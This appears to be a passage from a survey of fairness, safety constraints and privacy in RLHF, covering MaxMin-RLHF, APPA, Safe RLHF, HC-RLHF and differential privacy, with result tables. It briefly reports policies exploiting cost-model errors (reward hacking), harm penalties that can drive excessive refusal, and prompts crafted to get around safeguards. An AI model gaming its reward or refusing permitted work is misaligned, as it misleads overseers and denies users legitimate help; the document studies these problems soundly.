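Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 in *MaxMin-RLHF* to simulate annotators from two groups with different preferences. They varied the groups' sizes and measured how often a single reward model trained on both groups' choices predicted each group's choices correctly.

| Ratio of group sizes | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
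| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

The groups in the first row are equal in size. A two-to-one ratio was enough to push accuracy for the smaller group below chance.

In August 2026, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues compared pooled and separate reward models in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*. They simulated 60 annotators, 20 each preferring concise, detailed and technical answers, who made 971 comparisons in total. They then sorted the annotators into three clusters by their choices and fitted a small reward model to each.

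| | One pooled model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second group | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Third group | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Overall | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Gap between best and worst group | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

Gopinadh and colleagues call the second group the majority and conclude that majorities dominate pooled training. But all three groups had 20 annotators, so group size can't explain why the pooled model did best on the second. The pooled model's overall accuracy was also below 50%, which suggests a poor fit as well as a conflict of tastes. The test set had roughly 80 comparisons per group, so each group's accuracy has a margin of error of about 11 points, and the narrower gap could be chance. The overall gain of 21 points is too large to be chance, and it shows that choices are easier to predict when you know which group made them. The study didn't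 train a policy, so it doesn't show what a system should do when it can give only one answer.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed an answer to that question in 2024. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, learns a reward $r_u$ for each group $u$ and trains one policy to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

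The developer chooses the number of groups but doesn't need to know who belongs to which. Training goes as follows:

1. Start with one reward model per group.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that annotator's choices together.
3. Refit each reward model to its own annotators. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups stop changing.
4. Score the current policy with every reward model, find the group with the lowest average, and take a PPO step to raise that group's reward. Repeat this step until training ends.

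Suppose each group in the 80/20 example gets a reward of 1 from its preferred answer and 0 from the other. Without the KL penalty, the max-min policy gives each answer half the time. If a third answer is worth 0.7 to both groups, the max-min policy always gives that answer, while a policy that maximises average reward still chooses A. Max-min is therefore most attractive when a good compromise exists.

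In the first experiment, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for a simulated majority of 80% who wanted a positive tone and a minority of 20% who wanted brevity. With a single reward model, the reviews became positive but stayed long. With MaxMin-RLHF, they became positive and short. The majority was indifferent to length and the minority to tone, so the experiment shows that the method can find a compromise that suits both groups when one exists, but not how it handles a real conflict.

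The larger experiment used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu 2 and three pairs of simulated groups. The grouping procedure placed every annotator correctly after four rounds. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's according to each group's preferences. Each cell gives the win rates for the first and second groups.

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
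| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| One reward model, groups of equal size | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| One reward model, 10:1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The middle row is the fairer comparison for MaxMin-RLHF, which apparently learned from groups of equal size. Chakraborty and colleagues emphasise the contrast with the last row, where the second group is a small minority. Compared with the middle row, the second group gains between 2 and 8 points. Each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points because there were only 50 test prompts, although all six differences favour MaxMin-RLHF.

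### When a group has little data

A reward model fitted only to a small group's records may be inaccurate, and MaxMin-RLHF may then train the policy on that model more than on any other. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that the minority had to make up about 20% of the data before MaxMin-RLHF treated the two groups nearly equally.

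Their alternative assumes that groups share some tastes. A frozen language model turns each prompt and answer into $d$ features, and a shared layer trained on everyone's records combines these into $K$ traits. Each group has its own weight for each trait. With GPT-2's 768 features and two traits, the minority's records have to determine only two weights instead of 768 parameters. Policy training still follows the max-min rule. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that the developer knows which group each annotator belongs to.

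The paper claims that the error for every group shrinks as the whole dataset grows. That can't be true in general, because only a group's own records show how it weighs the traits. If a group contributed only one record, its weights would remain nearly unknown however many records other groups added. The method leaves less to estimate from a small group's data, but it still needs some data from that group.

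The experiments measured how well the policy's answers satisfied the minority, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the film-review task, the majority wanted brevity, while the minority wanted mainly a positive tone but also brevity. In the maths task, the majority mostly wanted short solutions and the minority mostly wanted long, step-by-step ones.

| Minority's share of data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
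|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A max-min policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths. Sharing traits helped at every percentage tested on reviews, where the groups shared a preference for brevity. On maths, where they wanted opposite things, it helped only up to 10%. Above that, the minority apparently had enough data for its own reward model, and the shared layer may have made that model worse. The maths scores are also erratic, with MaxMin-RLHF doing worse at 5% than at 1%, so the exact crossover is uncertain.

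### Adjusting the weights during training

MaxMin-RLHF uses only one group's reward at each step. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, April 2026) instead gives every group some weight and adjusts the weights as training proceeds. In its federated setting, a server's policy answers survey questions, and each group scores the answers with its own copy of a preference predictor and sends only the scores back to the server. APPA adds no noise to the scores, so it gives no differential privacy guarantee.

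The server keeps a running average $h_g$ of each group's past scores, and gives group $g$ a weight proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{1-h_g}{0.1}\right)$$

The formula that combines the groups' scores behaves much like a weighted average. If two groups score 0.8 and 0.7, the lower-scoring group gets about 73% of the weight.

APPA uses these weights only while a fairness index is below 0.99. The index is the average over questions of

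$$\frac{1}{1+(s/m)^2}$$

where $m$ is the mean of the groups' scores on a question and $s$ their standard deviation. Equal scores give an index of 1. Scores of 0.9 and 0.7 give 0.985, so a value close to 1 can hide a considerable gap. At 0.99 or above, the server uses a plain average.

Srewa and colleagues tested three small models on two sets of survey questions, one comparing countries and one comparing demographic groups in the US. Each model had to predict the share of a group that chose each option, or rank the options by popularity. The table shows the score of the worst-served group.

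| Task and model | Fine-tuning only | Average of groups | Lowest group only | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, shares: Gemma-2-2B | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.843 |
| Countries, shares: Llama-3.2-3B | 0.781 | 0.802 | 0.801 | 0.834 |
| Countries, shares: Qwen3-0.6B | 0.724 | 0.706 | 0.786 | 0.809 |
| Countries, ranking: Gemma-2-2B | 0.329 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| Countries, ranking: Llama-3.2-3B | 0.450 | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
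| Countries, ranking: Qwen3-0.6B | 0.351 | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |
| US groups, ranking: Gemma-2-2B | 0.318 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| US groups, ranking: Llama-3.2-3B | 0.253 | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |
| US groups, ranking: Qwen3-0.6B | 0.239 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |

APPA did best in all six comparisons between countries. The paper's headline gain of 28% over averaging comes from Gemma's ranking of options for different countries. On the US ranking task, APPA did slightly worse than fine-tuning alone for the worst group with two of the three models. When predicting shares for US groups, APPA beat both alternatives with Gemma and Llama, but with Qwen the lowest-group rule had a higher average score than APPA (0.823 against 0.780).

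Training on the lowest group alone should in principle give that group the best result. It usually did worse than APPA, which suggests a problem with the training process, such as the target changing too often, rather than a fault in the max-min goal.

The fairness index is less reliable evidence than these scores. In the predictions of shares for countries, the index under the lowest-group rule was 0.9993 to 0.9997 for the main measure and two others on most models. In six of nine cases, averaging scored exactly 0.0300 lower. A constant difference like this also cast doubt on Chen and colleagues' results for private DPO. Another limitation is that the groups' "opinions" were predictions from a model trained on survey data, so no person judged an answer.

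### The case for averaging

A serious argument for maximising average satisfaction comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, which Aouad and colleagues cite. If individuals and society both rank uncertain prospects consistently, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, then society's ranking must follow a weighted sum of individual satisfaction. Weighting people equally gives the same ranking as the average. A max-min rule, by contrast, may impose a large loss on many people to secure a small gain for a few.

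But this is a defence of averaging people's rewards, and the pooled reward model doesn't compute that average, as the example with the 30% minority shows. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss as distortion, the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average satisfaction a method achieves. Some loss is unavoidable when each person provides only one comparison. If people choose their favourite answer over their least favourite 99.3% of the time, any method has a worst-case distortion of at least 2.5, so it may achieve only 40% of the best possible average satisfaction. When people choose very consistently, the worst-case distortion of ordinary pooled training is at least about twice the unavoidable minimum, and it can be exponentially worse if the policy must stay close to the reference policy.

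Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a head-to-head vote, and it achieves the best possible worst case. In the 80/20 example it always answers A, so it protects the average but not the minority. Aouad and colleagues' simpler correction trains the reward model only on which answer wins more often, ignoring the margin. It recovers the ranking by average reward if people's tastes are spread symmetrically around the average. With simulated people, it reduced disagreement with the true average ranking from 12% of pairs to 8%. It doesn't fix the example with the 30% minority, where tastes are lopsided.

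### Who counts as worst off

The max-min rule gives a group the same protection whether it makes up 20% of users or 0.1%. In the two-answer example, a group of either size gets its preferred answer half the time. A group that dislikes every possible answer could remain the worst off throughout training and so determine every update, even if the policy can do little for it.

A more technical objection is that max-min depends on the zero point of each group's rewards, which is arbitrary. Adding a constant to one group's rewards fits the labels equally well but can change which group is worst off. If the minority's rewards in the 80/20 example were 1 for A and 2 for B, instead of 0 and 1, the max-min policy would always answer A, because that gives both groups a reward of 1 and any use of B would leave the majority with less. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted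 average ranks answers the same way for every set of group rewards consistent with the data. They conclude that max-min is not a well-defined goal for preference data.

A developer can respond by choosing a zero point, such as each group's reward under the reference policy. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), a paper on fair learning in general, compares several such rules. One maximises the smallest improvement over a baseline, and another minimises the largest shortfall from the best result each group could have had. Adding a constant to a group's rewards doesn't affect either rule, and the second stops favouring a group once it has its best possible result. Both rules still treat a unit of reward as equally important in every group. A Bradley–Terry model infers that unit from how consistently people choose, which may not match how much they care.

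*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a compromise that maximises total satisfaction while guaranteeing every person or group a minimum. A group gets extra weight only if it would otherwise fall below its minimum, as with the Lagrange multipliers used for fairness constraints. The table compares the rules in the 80/20 example.

| Rule | Policy answers A | Majority satisfied | Minority satisfied | All users satisfied |
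|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Proportional | 80% | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| Highest average, with at least 30% for each group | 70% | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| Max-min | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) favours Nash welfare, which multiplies the groups' rewards together, so a policy scores badly if any group gets almost no reward. With equal weight for each group, this also gives 50% here.

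### Finding the groups

Every rule that protects groups requires knowing who is in them. Gölz and colleagues point out that nobody can sort people into groups if each person gives a single unlabelled comparison. Shirali and colleagues show that even the average reward can't be learned from anonymous labels, although pairing each record with a second one from the same annotator allows an approximate correction. MaxMin-RLHF's grouping worked perfectly on simulated annotators with distinct tastes, but real people may not fall into clear groups. Even with simulated groups, the clusters that Gopinadh and colleagues found matched only partly, with an agreement score of 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

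If the system knows a user's group when it answers, it can avoid much of the conflict by giving A to one group and B to the other. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train one policy that takes a user's group memberships into account. The groups can overlap, and the method needs only one comparison from each person. For every group at once, it matches the best worst-case guarantee that Gölz and colleagues proved for a whole population. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and the policy is free to give it, the distortion for that group approaches 1, the value at which there is no loss.

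They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, not on text from a language model. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without group information. Serving a group with 1% of users still requires about ten times as many people in the data as serving a group with 10%. Shirali and colleagues note that a single policy may be preferable to separate answers where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste, and the developer then still has to choose how to combine the groups' preferences.

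## Constraining the policy instead of the reward model

Since a fair reward model can still produce an unfair policy, a developer may prefer to constrain the policy's answers directly, using methods from constrained reinforcement learning. These methods work fairly well for language models when a model or program can score each answer for harm. They are harder to apply to gaps between groups, because measuring a gap requires comparing answers across groups.

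### The constrained decision problem

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. A constrained decision problem adds one or more costs, each with a limit. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected costs stay within the limits:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le b_i\;\text{ for every cost } i$$

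For a language model, the prompt is the state and the answer is the action. Liu and colleagues note that many methods for learning from human feedback treat prompts as independent, so each sum has only one term.

### Fairness at every step

Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, study decisions that affect people repeatedly, such as a bank's decisions on loans. Each applicant has visible features, such as a credit score, and a hidden status, qualified or unqualified. The bank's decision can change both, for example if a rejected applicant closes some credit cards and their score changes. The bank maximises its total reward over $H$ steps, but at every step $h$ it must approve the same share of groups $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

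$$P(a_h^{\alpha}=1)=P(a_h^{\beta}=1)$$

This constraint is demographic parity at each step. If a bank approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other in the first year, then reverses the figures in the second, its overall rates are equal but it breaks the constraint in both years. Another version, equal opportunity, compares approval rates only among qualified applicants.

The algorithm counts how often each decision led to each outcome and adds a bonus for decisions it has rarely tried. It then finds the best policy that keeps the estimated gap below a tolerance, which shrinks as data accumulate. Deng and colleagues prove that the loss of reward and the unfairness both approach zero over many rounds, but the policy may still be unfair early on.

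Several of the algorithm's assumptions fail for language models. It needs a finite list of states that it can count, whereas almost every prompt is new. It assumes a yes-or-no decision, so a developer would have to choose an outcome to stand in for approval, such as answering rather than refusing. It also requires each person's group as an input, and in its basic form it uses a separate policy for each group. The training data must also record who was qualified. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot might be whether a request was legitimate, which is often a matter of opinion.

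If each prompt is a separate problem, there is only one step to constrain, but a long conversation could involve several. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses problems with many steps, where people compare whole sequences of actions and the policy must reach a minimum level of harmlessness.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024, first circulated in 2023) brought constrained reinforcement learning to language models. Annotators marked each answer as safe or unsafe against a list of 14 kinds of harm, then ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan may rank higher than a refusal for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness. Annotators agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7%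 when they gave a single overall preference.

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a cost model $C$, which gives more harmful answers higher scores. Let $y_w$ be the more harmful answer in a pair, and let $s$ be $+1$ for an answer marked unsafe and $-1$ for one marked safe. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(x,y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(x,y_l)\big)$$

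The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. These two terms are necessary because a limit requires a fixed zero point, which comparisons alone do not provide. A model trained without them classified 55.4% of answers correctly as safe or unsafe, compared with 95.6% for the first cost model trained with them.

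Ideally, no answer would have a cost above zero. Dai and colleagues judged this too hard to guarantee for every possible answer, so they required the average cost to be at most $-d$. They set $d$ to 0 in the first round of training and to 3 in the next two.

During training, a multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much the cost counts. With $\bar C$ as a running average of the policy's cost, each update is

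$$\ln\lambda\;\leftarrow\;\ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,(\bar C+d)$$

The policy's training step then weights the reward by $1/(1+\lambda)$ and the cost by $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The table shows an invented run with the third round's settings: $\alpha=0.04$, a limit of $-3$ and a starting multiplier of 1.

| Updates | Average cost | Excess over the limit | Multiplier at the end | Weight on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
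| Start | | | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1–5 | −1 | 2 | 1.62 | 62% |
| 6–10 | −2 | 1 | 2.35 | 70% |
| 11–15 | −4 | −1 | 1.58 | 61% |

The multiplier keeps rising in updates 6–10, although the cost is already falling, because the policy is still over the limit. The rule updates the multiplier's logarithm, so the multiplier never reaches zero, and training penalizes harm to some degree even when the policy is well within the limit. *LACONIC* (2026), which uses a multiplier to keep answers within an average length, describes how a cost proportional to length rewards shorter answers whenever the multiplier is above zero, and can make them extremely short. With harm as the cost, the equivalent failure would be refusing too often.

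Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, an early chat model, and ran three rounds of annotation and training. Before the second and third rounds, researchers searched for prompts that made the current model misbehave. The share of answers that annotators marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges rated the final model higher than Alpaca, by margins equivalent to winning about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

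These figures measure the effect of the whole process, including new data and attack prompts, on a model that often gave harmful answers. The comparison with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, is a better test of the multiplier. Weights of 5 or more, and of 0.5 or less, improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF did. A further run with the weight fixed at the value where the multiplier settled would show whether adjusting the weight during training helps in itself or only finds a better weight.

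Adjusting the multiplier can also make training unstable. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) points out that a developer releases the last version of the model, so good behaviour on average over the run isn't enough. Its method adds corrections to both the policy and multiplier updates. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model frozen and balances reward against cost as the model generates an answer.

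### Rare but severe harm

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still give some very harmful answers, because very safe answers offset them. If 90% of answers have a cost of −6 and 10% have a cost of 20, the average is −3.4, which meets Safe RLHF's limit of −3.

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) try to control the whole distribution of costs with a method called RAD. They sort the costs of the new policy's answers and the costs of the reference policy's answers, then compare the two lists position by position. Ideally, the new policy's cost would be lower at every position, from the safest answers to the most harmful. A developer can give more weight to some positions, such as those of the worst answers.

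The constraint RAD imposes is weaker than this ideal. It adds up the improvements over the reference policy, ignores any deterioration, and requires a total of at least 10. A policy that lowered the cost by 11 at 95% of positions but raised it by 20 at the worst 5% would score 10.45 and pass. The paper's guarantee of lower risk holds in full only if no position gets worse.

Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model suggest that the weighting matters. The cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's answers as safe, compared with 97% for the RAD version that counted only the worst answers and 92% for the version that weighted all positions equally. The version that counted only the worst answers scored lower than Safe RLHF on helpfulness, as rated by the reward model, and had a higher average cost, so it gave up some average safety to reduce the worst harms.

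The gains were smaller on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts from outside the training data. GPT-4o-mini judged the tail-focused version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%, with the rest tied. The difference is within the variation between the three training runs.

*Every Sample Counts* (2026) uses a stricter approach for supervised fine-tuning, with a separate multiplier for each training example, so good results on one example can't offset a violation on another. The method still constrains only the examples in the training set.

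### Testing a policy before release

A policy that meets its limit in training may exceed it on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test before release. Their method, HC-RLHF, works as follows:

1. Set aside some of the prompts for the test.
2. Train the policy on the rest with a multiplier, as in Safe RLHF, but add a safety margin to the measured cost.
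3. Generate answers to the $m$ test prompts and score them with the cost model. From their average $\bar C$ and standard deviation $s$, compute an upper bound on the true average cost:

$$U=\bar C+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

4. Release the policy if $U$ is within the limit. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

Here $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the chance of error the developer accepts. Suppose the average test cost is −0.5, the standard deviation is 8, the limit is 0 and the accepted chance of error is 10%. With 4,000 test prompts, the bound is −0.34 and the policy passes. With 100 prompts, the bound is 0.53 and the same policy fails because there is too little evidence that it is safe.

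Chittepu and colleagues prove that the probability of the method releasing a policy over the limit is at most the chosen value. The proof assumes that the average test cost is normally distributed, which is reasonable for a large test, and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. The second assumption fails if people start looking for prompts that get around the safeguards.

In 30 trials with an accepted error rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never released a policy over the limit. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials don't show whether the test would catch an unsafe one. In a separate comparison, HC-RLHF met all five limits while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, though each limit had only one run. In GPT-4's comparisons on 100 prompts, HC-RLHF's answers beat Safe RLHF's by 46% to 29% on harmlessness and 55% to 30% on helpfulness.

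A more serious problem is that the limit has no clear meaning, even though the certificate gives high confidence that the average cost is below it. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without the two safety-label terms that set the zero point in Safe RLHF. Adding 5 to every cost would fit those comparisons equally well but could turn a pass into a fail. Restoring the safety labels would fix this.

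### Errors in the cost model

Even with a fixed zero point, every guarantee so far concerns the cost model's scores, which may differ from actual harm. The model is trained on people's judgments and can reproduce their prejudices. Dai and colleagues' 70 annotators all came through one data company. Some reward models give lower scores to answers written in a dialect. If a cost model similarly scored a dialect as more harmful, the constraint would push the policy away from that dialect.

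A policy can also learn to exploit the cost model's mistakes. Dai and colleagues warn that long training against the same reward and cost models easily leads to this, so they compared versions from different points in training and chose one from before it happened. Any flaws in a released cost model may also spread to later research that reuses it. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still uses a cost model that Dai's team released.

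*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) identifies a conflict between the safety labels and the comparisons used to train Safe RLHF's cost models. Five answers to a prompt have five safety labels but yield ten comparisons. Even if all five answers are safe, the comparisons force some costs above others, which can push a safe answer's cost above zero. The paper also reports that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to alarming words. It marked advice to call a locksmith as unsafe, apparently because the answer mentioned picking a lock.

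Pandit and colleagues instead trained a classifier on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe. They tested it and the Safe RLHF cost model on answers to XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. On Safe RLHF's answers, the classifier scored 0.91, close to the human judges' 0.89. The cost model scored 0.07, which means it marked nearly every answer as unsafe, including refusals. Dai and colleagues had measured about 86% accuracy for a cost model trained on all three rounds of their data. The gap may therefore partly reflect a misplaced threshold, because Pandit and colleagues report the costs on a scale from 0 to 1.

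They still limit the average cost, but they also replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while that average exceeds the limit. They prove that a large enough penalty keeps the best policy close to the limit, but in the experiments they chose a moderate penalty by trial, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the trained model stays close to the limit. Human judges preferred the new system to Safe RLHF, with win rates of 59% on harmlessness over 1,172 prompts and 54% on helpfulness. Both the cost model and the penalty had changed, so this comparison can't show which change helped.

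### Discrimination and disclosure as costs

Safe RLHF's 14 kinds of harm include discrimination and privacy violation, so both affect its cost. But the cost model combines all 14 into one score, so the policy can meet the limit on that score by becoming safer about weapons while still revealing personal details. A separate limit for each kind of harm would prevent this. HC-RLHF's evaluation reports privacy and social bias separately, and HC-RLHF's answers did at least as well as Safe RLHF's in both. The published percentages imply only 83 prompts across eight categories, so each category's result is based on about ten prompts.

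A gap between groups is a different kind of quantity. A cost model can recognise an insulting answer, but it can't tell from one answer that women get shorter explanations than men. The developer has to compare averages across groups. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows how to write such a comparison as a cost limit, outside language models. If group $j$ earns an average reward of $\bar J_j$, the policy for group $i$ must satisfy

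$$\mathbb{E}[-r]\le\epsilon-\bar J_j$$

which means that group $i$'s reward can fall short of group $j$'s by at most $\epsilon$. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) instead adds a penalty for the gap to PPO's loss, counting both the rewards that agents have already received and those they can expect.

With a language model, raw reward scores would not work in this formula because they are not comparable across prompts. A developer could instead use the improvement in score over the reference policy's answer to the same prompt, which cancels any amount added to both scores. This would limit differences in how much groups gain from training, but not differences already present in the reference policy. An outcome that a program can count, such as refusals of harmless requests, would reflect both kinds of difference.

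Work on disclosure has gone further with language models, but it mostly changes the reward instead of setting a limit. It concerns personal information that an assistant handles while doing a task, such as a user's medical details in an email thread. *PrivAct* (2026) argues that if the reward simply adds helpfulness and leakage together, the model can make up for a small leak by being much more helpful. It therefore rewards helpfulness only when nothing leaks, and penalises helpfulness gained through a leak. *Contextual Candour* (2026) gives a language model a list of facts that the current user is not allowed to see, and the model checks whether an answer discloses any of them, even in paraphrase.

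*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) trains a model to reason about which disclosures suit the situation, using about 700 synthetic examples. On PrivacyLens, a human-annotated benchmark, it reports substantially fewer inappropriate disclosures with little loss of usefulness. This training does not provide differential privacy, so a membership inference attack can still reveal whose records were used to train the policy, even if the policy has learned to keep a user's address out of an email.

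### What each constraint can guarantee

A developer can check a constraint on the reward model, such as the one Choi and colleagues propose, against held-out human choices, but the constraint guarantees little about the policy. In the earlier example with short and detailed answers, training on the constrained reward model left the reference policy's 40-point gap in place. A constraint on the policy's answers would detect that gap, whatever its source, and the multiplier would rise until training reduced the gap.

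With a test like HC-RLHF's, a developer could then state, at a chosen confidence level, that the released policy's gap is below a limit for prompts like those in the test. This guarantee is strongest for outcomes that a program can count, such as refusals or the appearance of a known phone number. To measure harm or quality, the developer still needs a learned reward or cost model to score the answers, and that model has to be accurate for every group.

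The limit also has to apply to each group separately. Suppose a group supplies 1% of prompts and its answers have an average cost of 5, while everyone else's average is −3.5. The overall average is −3.4, so the policy meets a limit of −3. A test with 4,000 prompts would include only about 40 from that group. With a standard deviation of 8, the margin of error is 0.16 for the overall average but 1.65 for the group's. A developer who wants equally precise guarantees for small groups therefore has to collect extra test prompts from them.

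## Whether privacy and fairness can be had together

Privacy protection makes a shortage of data from small groups worse, because differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any one record and a small group has few records. But the same limit can also stop a handful of people from dominating the model. Liu and colleagues list privacy and fairness as separate open problems, and most of the evidence on how they interact comes from classifiers and ordinary language models.

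### Why the same noise costs a small group more

Suppose a developer has 9,500 judgements from a majority group and 500 from a minority group, and wants to estimate how often each group prefers one style of answer to another. Randomised response at $\varepsilon = 1$ multiplies the standard error of each estimate, the typical size of its chance error, by 2.2. The table assumes a win rate near one half.

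| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 9,500 | 500 |
| Standard error with true labels | 0.5 points | 2.2 points |
| Standard error with randomised labels | 1.1 points | 4.8 points |

The error grows by the same proportion for both groups, but this adds 0.6 percentage points for the majority and 2.6 for the minority. If 55% of each group prefers the first style, the majority's estimate will still almost certainly be above 50%, but the chance that the minority's estimate falls below 50% rises from about 1% to 15%.

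This calculation applies when the developer estimates each group's preferences separately. If the groups have the same preferences, a pooled model can learn them from all 10,000 labels.

A trusted collector can avoid most of this loss. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the collector needs to add noise of only about 1.4 votes to each group's total, which is 0.3 percentage points for the minority and 0.015 for the majority. The minority's noise is 19 times as large as the majority's, but still small compared with the minority's sampling error of 2.2 points.

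DP-SGD can hurt a small group through clipping and noise. A model often fits a small group worse, which gives that group's records larger gradients, and clipping shrinks large gradients the most. Suppose the minority supplies 5% of a batch with gradients of length 4, the majority's gradients have length 1, and the clipping threshold is 1. Before clipping, the minority contributes up to 0.20 to the average gradient and the majority up to 0.95. Clipping cuts the minority's contribution to at most 0.05 and doesn't change the majority's.

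Cho and Sun's linear reward model avoids this problem if the cap is high enough to leave every gradient unchanged, but the noise remains. In a batch of 256 records, about 13 come from the minority. With a cap of 1 and a noise multiplier of 4, the noise in any direction is nearly a third of the largest total gradient those 13 records could contribute, but less than 2% of the largest total the majority could contribute.

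### What happened in classifiers

Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found in 2019 that DP-SGD reduced accuracy more for some groups than for others in models that classified faces by gender and age, and tweets by sentiment. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and the studies that followed. Some of these studies found unequal losses in accuracy even when the groups were the same size, and a large group could lose more than a small one if its data were more complex and produced larger gradients.

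Demelius and colleagues then ran their own tests on six datasets at $\varepsilon = 5$. One dataset compared two handwritten digits, and the other five compared groups of people. DP-SGD lowered overall accuracy on all six and significantly widened the accuracy gap on four. The result also depended on the measure, since on census income data the gap widened in accuracy but not in AUROC.

An earlier study suggested that the problem comes mainly from reusing training settings chosen for non-private models. Demelius and colleagues found that choosing settings for the private model narrowed the accuracy gap on three datasets, but brought it back to the non-private level on only one. Very strong privacy can also narrow the gap by making predictions close to random for everyone, so a small gap is hard to interpret unless accuracy is also reported.

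Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, 2026) found that under differential privacy, accuracy stayed acceptable for some groups but fell to nearly random for others, often underrepresented ones. A theoretical analysis of two-layer networks, *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026), similarly shows that DP-SGD disproportionately raises the error on rare kinds of example.

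### What happened in language models

The results for language models conflict. *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that private fine-tuning made gender, racial and religious bias worse. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) found less stereotyping in VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model that Google trained from scratch with DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 2$. The table shows how often each model gave the more stereotypical text a higher probability, where 50% is neutral.

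| Test | VaultGemma (1B, private) | Gemma 3 (1B) | Gemma 2 (2B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, next sentence | 52.0% | 54.1% | 57.6% |
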